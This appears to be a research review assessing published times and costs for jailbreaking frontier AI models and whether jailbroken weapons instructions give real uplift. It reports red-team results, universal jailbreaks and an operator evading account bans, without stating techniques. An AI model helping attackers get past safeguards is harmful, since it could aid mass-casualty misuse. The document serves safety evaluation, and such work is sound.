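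Counting attempts measures effort more closely than counting time. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the number of high-risk jailbreaks per thousand queries to any of their time measures, because their rounds varied in size. They excluded users who had 5 per cent or less of their queries refused, since they may have been using the free access for something else. But this measure counts a query that an expert has thought about for an hour the same as one that a script sends in a second.

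*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts strategies instead of queries, and estimates the hazard, which is the chance that the next strategy will work after all the earlier ones have failed. The constant-rate model assumes that the hazard never changes. Collecting the same kind of data from human testers would let researchers check that assumption for them too.

Some studies count conversation turns. In *ADVERSA* (2026), one AI model attacks another for up to ten rounds, and the score is the first round that the judges call a success. A round counts even if the attacking model refuses to write a prompt and the target receives nothing. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) counts rounds until a model first gives a wrong answer, rather than until a jailbreak, but it handles unfinished conversations well by right-censoring them. Turns are a poor measure of a tester's total effort, because a jailbreak that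 takes three turns may have followed a hundred abandoned conversations.

For automated attacks, computing effort is a more informative measure. Every attack on two models might succeed within the permitted number of queries, giving both a success rate of 100 per cent, even though one model took ten times as much computing to break. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore measures how many arithmetic operations an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate.

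FAR.AI bases its ranking on money, which can in principle combine labour, queries and computing in one figure. Timm and colleagues assume an attacker who tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and fully tests only the promising ones. For chemistry on Gemini 3.1 Pro, they estimate a cost of $307 with this quick check and about $3,300 without it. They also give less credit for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea expose a model less than ten separate ideas do.

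When the random search found nothing, Timm and colleagues reported a lower bound of $14,200, using the same reasoning that turns H fruitless hours into a lower bound of H/3. This was the result in biology for all four leading models, including the two that were cheap to break in other fields. The bound applies only to the kinds of attack in the search, which did not include methods that adapt to the model's replies.

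These dollar figures cover the developer's charges for using the model. They leave out wages and apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. A developer could double its model's figure by doubling its prices, without changing the safeguards.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single time with a curve for each tester. The curve shows how many dangerous requests the tester has got the model to answer after a given number of hours spent evading safeguards, with partial credit for partly useful answers. If a tester finds a universal jailbreak after 30 hours, the curve stays near zero and then rises steeply. A single time to jailbreak would badly misdescribe the progress of a tester who needs a new trick for every question, because that curve climbs slowly.

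The method can also include account bans. To avoid wasting testers' time, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds hours to their score instead of banning them. A separate team works out how many hours to add by trying to open new accounts.

The curve shows how much the safeguards would slow an attacker down. If a project needs r answers and an attacker can get Q of them a day without safeguards, the work takes r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion. For example, a project that needs 60 answers at four a day takes 15 days without safeguards, and 45 days if evasion takes 30. Clymer and colleagues warn that their model is simple and that its inputs are highly uncertain, but E(r) is still much closer to what a developer needs to know than the time to a first success.

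### What a published time should come with

None of the following details requires a developer to describe the jailbreak itself. To make a time interpretable, a system card or test report should state:

- the version of the model, the date, which safeguards were on, and what the testers could see of them
- when the clock started, and whether practice and earlier preparation count
- the standard for success, including the number of questions, who judged the answers, and how reliably the jailbreak had to work
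- how many people took part, how experienced they were, and the hours of each successful tester as well as of the whole group
- whether the hours come from records, logs or memory, with a range if they are an estimate
- the number of queries and the computing time, separately from human hours
- whether the testers discovered, adapted or reused the technique
- whether the developer banned accounts during the test or added time for bans
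- the hours of the testers who failed, and why they stopped.

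## The reported times and the evidence behind each

Testers have published only a few figures for how long it takes to jailbreak a model, and not all of them concern weapons. The most widely quoted come from the British government's testers. The others are estimates by practitioners and claims by companies that sell security. FAR.AI has published a price instead of a time.

### The British government's timings

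The UK AI Security Institute's two best-known times come from tests of two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. In each test, an expert looked for one technique that would make the model comply with a high proportion of the biological requests it should have refused. This took about 10 minutes on the first system and more than seven hours on the second. The expert reused a public attack on the first and had to invent one for the second, so the fortyfold gap is not a difference between two discovery times.

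Even the 10-minute figure is slightly uncertain. According to the institute's report, the expert spent that time finding and applying a publicly known weakness, but Davies, who leads the red team, said in his talk that the team already knew about the attack. If he is right, the 10 minutes went mostly to applying it, and someone who had to find it first would have needed longer.

The public attack presumably no longer worked on the second system, since the expert needed a new one. That helps protect against the many would-be attackers who can copy a technique but can't invent one. The institute expects a novice would take far longer than its expert to develop a similar attack, but this is a prediction, not a measured time.

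The institute doesn't name the two systems. Davies mentioned Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and two OpenAI products, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, as examples of his team's work, but he didn't say whether either time came from that work. If both systems came from one developer, the gap is evidence that the developer improved its safeguards in six months, but if they came from two, it may mostly reflect an existing difference between the companies. It is also unclear whether the expert tested the systems before or after release, so they may not have had all the protections that customers' versions had.

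#### Gaps between fields and between developers

On one model, Davies's team took about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. This comparison is cleaner than the fortyfold one because the same team attacked the same model. Davies attributes the difference to developers investing in blocking a narrow set of requests. The institute adds that some defences, such as extra monitoring models, may cover only one kind of misuse, and that a topic is easier to block if few people have a good reason to ask about it.

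Davies thinks this is also why outsiders find the state of jailbreaking hard to follow. A model can look very robust in its system card, and then people quickly post toxic output from it on social media. Both can be accurate, because the card may describe the model's robustness to biology requests, while the posts may show output in an area the developer had barely defended.

Davies also compared the latest models from different developers, some of which took his team about 30 minutes and others about five hours. A chart in the institute's report makes the same kinds of comparison, and according to its caption, the models from different developers were tested with biological requests. The caption also gives a stricter standard than the one for the 10-minute and seven-hour times, since answers had to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Davies's figures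 probably come from the same tests. If so, his five hours and the earlier seven may be times for meeting slightly different standards.

The sizes of these gaps are very uncertain. Under the constant-rate model, if two tasks were equally hard and each was attempted once, the times would differ by a factor of thirty or more, in either direction, about 6 per cent of the time, and by a factor of ten or more about 18 per cent of the time. But Davies was summarising experience from more than one pair of attempts, and the institute reports that jailbreaks outside biology are often much easier to find. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the gap between fields well, but the figure of thirty is unreliable.

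The institute found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, even within a category that the developer had otherwise defended. Finding a universal jailbreak for a model can therefore take hours even though the model answers some malicious requests immediately. Models with public weights took very little time to break, about as little as the worst-defended closed models.

#### Investment or intelligence

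Davies hasn't seen evidence that safeguards have improved mainly because cleverer models can detect attempts to misuse them, as some people expected when he started this work. In the public contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models did resist attacks slightly better, but the effect was small compared with the fortyfold difference. The institute thinks a more capable model can be easier to attack if its developer doesn't strengthen the defences to match.

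The contest data count against intelligence as the explanation, but they don't measure investment. Showing that investment is responsible would require comparing what developers spent on safeguards with how long testers took to break their models, and developers don't usually publish what they spend. The gap between fields on a single model is better evidence. Biology took five hours and other harms took 10 minutes, which the model's general ability can't easily explain because it was the same in both cases.

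FAR.AI's tests provide a similar case from outside government. Timm and colleagues tested two successive versions of Grok with the same 500 attacks, which an experienced red-teamer had put together. Ten of the attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to break as Grok 4.3, or easier. If Grok had become safer because it was more capable, it should have improved in more than one field. The improvement looks much more like the result of the company's work on biology safeguards.

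### Six hours on GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) names the model, the tester and the time, which is rare. UK AISI tested the model's safeguards before release and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. Developing it took six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI doesn't say whether that was one person's time or several people's combined.

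OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. UK AISI couldn't check whether the final version worked, because the one it received had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier set of safeguards, and the released product may have been harder to break.

OpenAI's system card gives a time for hacking but none for biological weapons. For biology, OpenAI reports that persistent expert red-teamers could jailbreak the model itself, but that a classifier caught the most important of these jailbreaks. The final version blocked every serious jailbreak that OpenAI had verified.

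The six-hour figure and the institute's earlier seven-hour figure come from different fields, so comparing them doesn't show that safeguards have stopped improving. Safeguards against hacking are difficult to build because security professionals need much of the same help as criminals. A single success is also weak evidence of the average time. Under the constant-rate model, one success after six hours is compatible with an average of about 1.6 to 240 hours.

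Davies said his team responds with more sophisticated attacks whenever developers make progress. Six hours of work by a better-equipped team in 2026 may therefore reflect stronger safeguards than six hours would have in 2024.

Davies's team also told The New York Times that in a recent test it got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in "about six hours". This is almost certainly the same test, so the institute and OpenAI agree on the time, but the article doesn't add a second measurement.

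### The anthrax demonstration

The same article, from May 2026, opens with a demonstration at the institute's offices in London. Four of its experts tried to get an AI chatbot to give instructions for producing anthrax as a weapon. The chatbot refused at first, but after the experts used automated tools, it eventually gave what the newspaper described as detailed instructions. The newspaper agreed to withhold the system's name for safety reasons.

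The article's only indication of how long this took is the word "eventually", and it doesn't identify the anthrax chatbot as ChatGPT. The six hours it gives a few paragraphs later are for hacking, but a hurried reader could easily think the article says the institute got anthrax instructions from ChatGPT in six hours.

Even an exact time would have been hard to interpret. People demonstrating an attack to a reporter usually choose one they expect to work, so the experts may well have reused one they had developed earlier. The article also doesn't mention any biologist checking the answer, so readers have only the reporter's description of it. The institute has biologists who could have checked it, and it has found elsewhere that jailbroken answers are about as accurate as those from models without safeguards.

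The demonstration is still good evidence that in spring 2026 a leading government team could get past at least one system's safeguards on a very dangerous subject. It can't show whether that system was typical, because the public doesn't know which system it was or how well its developer had defended it.

### What practitioners estimate

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has estimated that it takes several days to get a model to produce the most dangerous material and minutes to get milder material. Valen Tagliabue, the freelance jailbreaker, has spoken of days or weeks.

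Gleave's estimate and Davies's figures of five hours and 10 minutes both give a longer time for one field than for the other, which is some reassurance that the difference is real. But if Gleave's three days are working days, his longer time is about 24 hours, nearly five times what the institute needed. He may have had better-defended models in mind, wanted a more reliable jailbreak, or been counting calendar days, which include sleep and other work.

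Tagliabue's result in one public contest fits his estimate. He was the first to beat Anthropic's public demonstration, after more than five calendar days, and might have needed longer to find a universal jailbreak.

Nobody can check these estimates, but an experienced tester is drawing on many attempts, whereas each of the institute's published times may come from a single success. However, testers don't remember all their attempts equally well. A jailbreak that took two weeks is more memorable than one that took an afternoon, and testers may forget the models they gave up on.

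### Claims from companies that sell security

Companies that sell protection for AI systems have a commercial reason to report that the systems are easy to break, and this affects which results they publish. A company can promote itself by announcing that it broke a famous model in half an hour, but it will probably keep quiet if it spends two weeks on the model and fails. The times these companies publish are therefore likely to be shorter than their typical times, even if every published time is accurate.

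#### AIM Intelligence and Claude Opus 4.6

AIM Intelligence, a Seoul company, announced that its red team had bypassed Claude Opus 4.6's safeguards and obtained detailed instructions for chemical and biological weapons. According to CIO Influence's *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*, the team did this "in just 30 minutes following its release on February 6".

The sentence could mean that the team worked on the model for 30 minutes at some point after its release, or that it succeeded within 30 minutes of the launch. In the second case, the team must have been waiting with attacks ready, and the 30 minutes don't include any time it spent preparing them. Either way, half an hour is short for inventing a new technique, so the team probably adapted one it already had.

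AIM Intelligence's reported time is plausible, because Davies's team, which had no security product to sell, needed about as long for some developers' latest models. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, has published an image of a jailbreaker getting past the biology safeguards on the same Claude model. The image supports AIM Intelligence's claim that the safeguards could be beaten, but not its claim about how long it took.

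What the team obtained is less clear. AIM Intelligence mentions both a chemical and a biological weapon, so its attack worked on more than one question, but that doesn't make it a universal jailbreak. An answer can also be "detailed" without being correct.

#### Cisco's five turns

News reports have treated two separate claims from Cisco, which makes networking and security products, as one. The first is that its researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns and obtained information about biological weapons. The Wall Street Journal reported this in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

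The second claim, that attacks succeeded between 8 and 88 per cent of the time, comes from a published document, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026). Conley and Chang tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made a total of 6,986 longer attacks across the models, in which the attacker could respond to the model's answers. The range comes from these longer attacks.

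The 88 per cent figure that The Next Web put in a headline about bioweapon queries combines many kinds of request, including hate speech, murder and attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, so it isn't specific to bioweapons. The highest rate was for a version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and the lowest was for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, not for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

| Models | Longer attacks that succeeded |
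|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 43.5% |
| OpenAI's four models | 12.2% to 24.7% |
| Anthropic's five models | 11.2% to 16.2% |
| Amazon's three models | 7.9% to 30.9% |

Conley and Chang warn readers not to treat these rates as measurements of actual harm. They tested the underlying models without the content filters and other protections that a finished product may have. This matters a great deal for biology, where developers rely heavily on classifiers. They also chose prompts partly because those prompts tended to work.

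The study also provided little evidence about a single model's performance in any one category, because in most categories each model faced only five attacks. If all five failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

All three Amazon models resisted the multi-turn attacks far better than the single-turn ones. The success rate against Nova Lite, for instance, was about 35 percentage points lower in the multi-turn test. This is odd, because an attacker who can respond to a model's answers should do at least as well as one who gets a single try. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different requests, so the gap reflects the choice of requests as well as the extra turns.

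The Grok result seems to count against Davies's view that intelligence matters little. Turning on reasoning, which lets the model think before it answers, halved the attacks' success rate with no other change to the test. Reasoning makes a model more capable, so this kind of capability seems to help it resist attacks. However, Cisco's researchers measured how often a large batch of attacks worked, not how long the best attack took to find, so reasoning may not help much against the determined experts on Davies's team.

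The public evidence for Cisco's five-turn figure is a newspaper report, not a technical document. Five turns might take a few minutes to type, but the figure leaves out any earlier failed attempts. "Information about biological weapons" could also mean anything from history to a protocol. The biology and terrorism experts who, according to The Next Web, found some answers "dangerously accurate" were judging real users' conversations with ChatGPT, not Cisco's tests. The Next Web's article includes no reply to Cisco from the three developers.

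### FAR.AI's prices

FAR.AI launched its leaderboard on 29 July 2026. It had tested the models after their release, through the ordinary paid service for software developers, during one week in late June and another in mid-July. The leaderboard gives the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by trying random combinations of known techniques. That cost was $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for hacking alone, and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost of finding one, if one exists, at more than $14,000.

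The closest thing to a reported time for a successful attack is a remark in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that someone could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about 15 minutes with a simple web search. They would then still have to combine the building blocks, test the combinations and recognise one that worked reliably, steps that FAR.AI's software carried out.

Timm and colleagues describe their method in far more detail than anyone else who has published a figure. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields, and had outside specialists review half of them. Three automated graders scored each answer for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful detail, and an answer had to pass all three. FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted copy before publication so they could correct factual errors.

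FAR.AI's own red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand to check the graders. The graders' labels matched theirs 89 per cent of the time and rarely marked a harmless answer as a jailbreak. But the graders missed nearly a quarter of the real jailbreaks, and about a third of those in biology.

The graders' missed successes weaken the finding that random search found no universal biology jailbreak in any of the four leading models. If the graders missed a third of every technique's successes in biology, a technique that worked every time would score about 67 per cent, below FAR.AI's 75 per cent threshold for a universal jailbreak. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the same graders recognised the ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. But some techniques that should have qualified may have scored below the threshold.

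Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would have meaningfully helped anyone cause harm. They argue that this wouldn't change the ranking because the differences between models were so large. They also found that other ways of calculating the cost changed the dollar figures but not the ranking, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any particular figure.

FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5, so a price can be compared with a time for the same model. In the week of 29 June, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any field, including hacking. Before the model's release in April, UK AISI's experts had found one for hacking in six hours. OpenAI changed its safeguards between the two tests, which may fully explain the difference. But FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which human experts use constantly. A model listed as very expensive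 to break on the leaderboard might therefore still take a skilled team only a few hours.

### Newer figures

The large hour counts in OpenAI's more recent documents measure computing time. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It later reported 200,000 hours for one portion of its automated testing of GPT-6 Astra, although the two figures may not cover the same kinds of work. Both figures measure the effort OpenAI put into searching rather than the time it took to succeed.

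Newer claims about attacks on released products tend to be in calendar time. GNET, for example, reports that someone jailbroke Claude Fable 5 within two days of its release in June 2026. Thousands of people may have been trying in that time, so the total amount of work is unknown.

### Documents and interviews

The table sets out what supports each claim. "Unclear" means that the published accounts don't settle the point.

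| Reported figure | Tester and model | Field | Before release? | How success was judged | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes; over 7 hours | UK AISI, two unnamed models | Biology | Unclear | High rate of compliance | Report by the UK AI Security Institute |
| 5 hours; 10 minutes | UK AISI, one unnamed model | Biology; other harms | Unclear | Probably also by accuracy | Talk by Davies |
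| 30 minutes; 5 hours | UK AISI, unnamed models from different developers | Biology, probably | Unclear | Probably also by accuracy | Talk by Davies |
| 6 hours | UK AISI, GPT-5.5 | Hacking | Yes | Worked on all of OpenAI's test requests | System card from OpenAI |
| No time given | UK AISI, unnamed model | Biology | Unclear | Reporter's description | Article in The New York Times |
| Several days; minutes | Adam Gleave, no single model | Most dangerous material; milder material | Unclear | Personal experience | Estimate |
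| Days or weeks | Valen Tagliabue, no single model | Unclear | Unclear | Personal experience | Estimate |
| 30 minutes | AIM Intelligence, Claude Opus 4.6 | Chemistry and biology | No | The company's own account | Announcement carried by CIO Influence |
| Five turns | Cisco; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Biology | Unclear | Unclear | Newspaper report relayed by The Next Web |
| $58; $278; over $14,000 | FAR.AI; Grok 4.5; Gemini 3.1 Pro; Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Weapons and hacking | No | Automated graders, on at least 75% of requests | Technical report by Timm and colleagues |

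Most people want to know how long it takes to get weapons instructions out of a particular model. Of the claims in the table, only AIM Intelligence's gives that time in minutes or hours, and it comes from the company's own publicity. The best-documented claims measure something else or don't name the model. The GPT-5.5 result is a working time for a named model, but it is for hacking. The institute's seven-hour figure is for biology, but the model is unnamed. FAR.AI names its models and covers weapons, but it measures money rather than time.

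The figures also tend to suit whoever published them. AIM Intelligence, which sells security products, reported success in half an hour. In the 2026 classifier study by Anthropic, which sells models, successful testers averaged about 27 to 100 hours, depending on the system. Much of the difference between the two companies' figures must come from the systems tested and the standards for success. UK AISI, which sells neither models nor security products, has reported both very short and fairly long times.

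## Does a short time show that a model is dangerous?

When AIM Intelligence announced that it had got weapons instructions out of Claude Opus 4.6 in half an hour, the obvious conclusion was that the model was dangerous. But that doesn't follow from the half-hour alone. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Testers got the instructions quickly.
2. The instructions are correct and complete.
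3. People who want to do harm could match the testers.
4. The released model behaves like the tested one.
5. The instructions add to what such people could already find or do.

If all five are true, the model raises the risk of mass harm.

Arguments with many steps are often weaker than they seem. Someone who thinks each of the five premises is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should think there is about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) that all five are true. Supporters of the argument can accept that figure, because a one-in-three chance that a product makes mass killing easier is a very good reason not to release it. They need evidence for each premise, though not proof, and that evidence varies a lot between models and attackers.

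### The case for worry

The strongest case that models are dangerous rests on what they know, not on how quickly someone can jailbreak them. Biosecurity experts used to see the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up in a laboratory and can't easily get from a textbook, as a barrier to misuse. Richard Moulange, an AI policy specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin in January 2026 that AI was weakening this barrier. His main evidence was the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about why laboratory experiments have gone wrong. Virologists scored 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities and teams of experts scored about 40 per cent, while the best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45 per cent. Moulange said that people in his field had expected AI to take a few more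 years to reach this point, then realised that it seemed to be there already.

Anthropic has written that models are in some cases "outpacing specialists on their own turf". The UK AI Security Institute concludes from its tests that "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding". Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 57 novices and wrote in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that AI models "may be materially lowering one of the most important historical barriers" to biological weapons, the need for expertise.

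*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology. Seventy per cent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. They thought the main threat was AI making it easier for less skilled groups and states to start developing one.

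The jailbreak times are the last step in this argument. If models can explain how to do dangerous work, and only safeguards keep attackers from getting that information, it is alarming that an expert can get past some of those safeguards within a few hours.

### How much the speed matters

Testers got some results quickly, but few times have been published, and most are for getting a model to comply with test requests, not for getting a complete set of instructions. Anthropic assumes that an attacker would need weeks or months of help from a model. Someone willing to spend months on a weapon is unlikely to give up because the jailbreak takes seven hours instead of ten minutes, so whether a jailbreak exists matters more for that attacker than how long it takes to find.

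A short time matters for attackers who would lose interest after an afternoon. It also makes the company less likely to notice the attack, because a long one usually leaves a record of refused requests. So speed mostly helps impulsive or unskilled attackers, who are also the least likely to be able to carry out the instructions.

### Whether the instructions would work

The best evidence that a model's instructions can work comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which asks models to write protocols, or step-by-step instructions for laboratory procedures. AI graders score each protocol's feasibility on a ten-point scale, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024. The institute then checked selected protocols in a real laboratory and found them feasible there too.

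A laboratory check is much stronger evidence than a grader's opinion. However, the institute chose which protocols to check, so its success with them doesn't show much about how often a model's protocols would work. Each protocol also covers only one procedure, and making a weapon would take many. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes the stronger claim that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from manufactured DNA.

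Models do much worse at some other steps. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) watched novices use AI models for laboratory work and found that the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and chemicals to use. The novices with models asked for their first materials sooner than those with only the internet, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The UK AI Security Institute also found that models released up to October 2025 could look up the pieces of a DNA design but struggled to put the whole design together. A novice may not be able to tell which steps a model gets right.

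The only evidence on whole plans is expert opinion. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that Amazon ran on one of its models before release. More than 500 non-experts each planned a hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, some with the model's help. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security graded each plan without knowing whether the participant had used the model.

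| Field | Model's instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance that a model-assisted plan reaches delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% |
| Biological | 19% | 7% |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% |

The figures in the last column are the lowest of the graders' average estimates, so they are conservative estimates of what the plans could achieve. Even so, the gap between the columns is large. In chemistry, graders thought most of the model's instruction was as good as an expert teacher's, but they still expected nearly all of the plans to fail.

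Judging by UK AISI's comparisons, a jailbreak doesn't make a model's answers much less accurate. The second premise is therefore well supported for single procedures and for the better models since late 2024, but nobody has shown that it holds for everything an attacker would need.

### Whether attackers could match the testers

Published times come from some of the world's best jailbreakers, who often don't face the account bans that an attacker would. UK AISI expects novices to be far slower.

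The usual reply is that only one person has to be good at jailbreaking, because others can copy a published technique until the developer blocks it. By this reasoning, how long the technique keeps working matters more than how long it took to invent.

The skilled person can also sell access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's operator got around the restrictions for them, so the scientists didn't have to know how. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days. Account bans may therefore slow an organised group much less than a lone user.

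Zhang and colleagues think that ordinary people can already get what they want from AI models. In their experiment, 89.6 per cent of the participants with AI models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, but this figure includes everyone who simply didn't mention a problem. The participants were answering test questions, which safeguards may block less often than a request for a weapon, and some had worked with AI models before. Only 11 per cent used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with stricter biological protections. The figure shows that safeguards in 2025 did little to stop novices from asking about sensitive biology, but not that novices could match an expert red-teamer against the best-defended models of 2026.

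Few people are good at both jailbreaking and biology, so most attackers would need either a partner or a model with safeguards so weak that jailbreaking it takes no skill. Such a model is probably easier to find than a partner, since UK AISI reports that basic, widely available jailbreaks still work on some recent models.

### Whether the released model is the one they tested

Testers often report a flaw so that the developer can fix it. In Amazon's study, the model helped non-experts most with radiological plans. Amazon then trained the model against that kind of misuse and updated its content filter. When Amazon repeated the study, the model no longer exceeded any of the thresholds. Gupta and colleagues themselves point out that the published results therefore describe a model that the public never got.

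OpenAI likewise changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI broke them in six hours, but the institute couldn't confirm that the changes worked. A developer's statement that it has fixed a flaw is weaker evidence than a retest by the people who found it.

A released model can also be more capable than the tested one, because outside programmers build software that gives it tools and lets it work through long tasks. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best such software raised models' average success on a set of programming problems by almost 40 per cent compared with a basic setup. The effect may differ in biology, but testing a model without such software can underestimate what people will do with it a few months later.

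For models with public weights, repairs make little difference, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute, using outside data, put these models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, most abilities that safeguards on closed models now restrict will be available without safeguards within a year.

### Whether the help adds anything

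A model can give correct instructions to someone who could have found them anyway. To measure uplift, researchers compare people who have AI models with similar people who have only the internet. Four studies with novices or non-experts give very different results.

| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Difficult biology questions and computer tasks | About 17% correct with models, 5% without |
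| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Writing a protocol for recovering a virus | Odds of a feasible protocol 4.7 times as high with models |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Planning an attack on paper | Material uplift in the radiological field only |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |

#### Work on a computer

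Zhang and colleagues gave their novices up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models often scored even higher alone, so the novices probably lowered their scores.

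The researchers summarise the result as "4.16 times more accurate", but this is a ratio of odds. The share of correct answers rose about three and a half times. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* made the British result sound larger than it is in the same way, by reporting a ratio of odds as models making non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol. If, for example, 20 per cent of people could do it with the internet alone, multiplying their odds by 4.7 would raise that to 54 per cent, which is 2.7 times as many. The effect is still big, and even the bottom of the institute's confidence interval is 2.8 times the odds.

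Zhang and colleagues found an exception in one task, a virology design problem, where participants without models scored 58 per cent and those with them scored 53 per cent. Everyone had received the scientific paper the problem was based on, and the researchers suspect that models help most with finding the right source. Missing instructions and some refusals by the models make the result less reliable. But if the researchers are right, a model adds less for an attacker who already knows what to read.

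#### Plans on paper

Gupta and colleagues counted a model as providing uplift only if it improved at least one of the graders' scores by at least a tenth of the scale, the improvement was statistically significant, and it appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. Only the radiological plans met this strict standard.

The model's instruction was as good in chemistry as in the radiological field, but the chemistry plans made with its help were not measurably better in technical quality than those made with a search engine. Expert-level answers are therefore not enough to show uplift. If a tester shows a reporter an impressive answer, that is evidence for the second premise but not for the fifth.

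The strict definition could also obscure smaller effects. In chemistry, participants who revised their plans with the model improved practical aspects such as avoiding detection, but not by enough to meet the definition. Biology, the field developers worry about most, showed the least uplift of the four fields.

#### Work in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial so far, between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone could use the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without human help on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

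Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The models helped with parts of the work. Among participants with models, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner and got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

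That range includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit. The researchers had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish, but so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, says the results surprised many experts, who had predicted a larger effect.

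The work was easier for participants than it would be for an attacker, who would have to find a laboratory and buy the materials. But the models were less useful than they could have been, because participants had only four hours of training in how to use them, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that novices needed a demonstration more than another explanation.

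UK AISI's own laboratory studies sound more worrying. UK AISI reports that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks when they have a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But people who get further in an experiment also have more to ask about, so heavy use could be a result of success. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the cell-growing task and did not find it. UK AISI also found that models outperform people with doctorates at solving laboratory problems, with the best models ahead by almost 90 per cent, and that since mid-2025 they have done so with photographs too. Those tests assessed the models' answers, so they don't show whether a novice could act on them.

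*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which staff with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Hong and colleagues list it among trials with ten or fewer participants, too few to settle the question.

#### People who already know some biology

These trials mostly leave out people with university training, who may gain most. Moulange told Wiblin that researchers hadn't really found uplift among novices but were finding it among people with doctoral training. He said Anthropic's trials showed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped such people little, Claude Opus 4 helped them meaningfully, and Claude Opus 4.5 helped them almost enough to reach the company's critical threshold. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes a similar point about people with basic university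 training, who can ask better questions and spot more mistakes.

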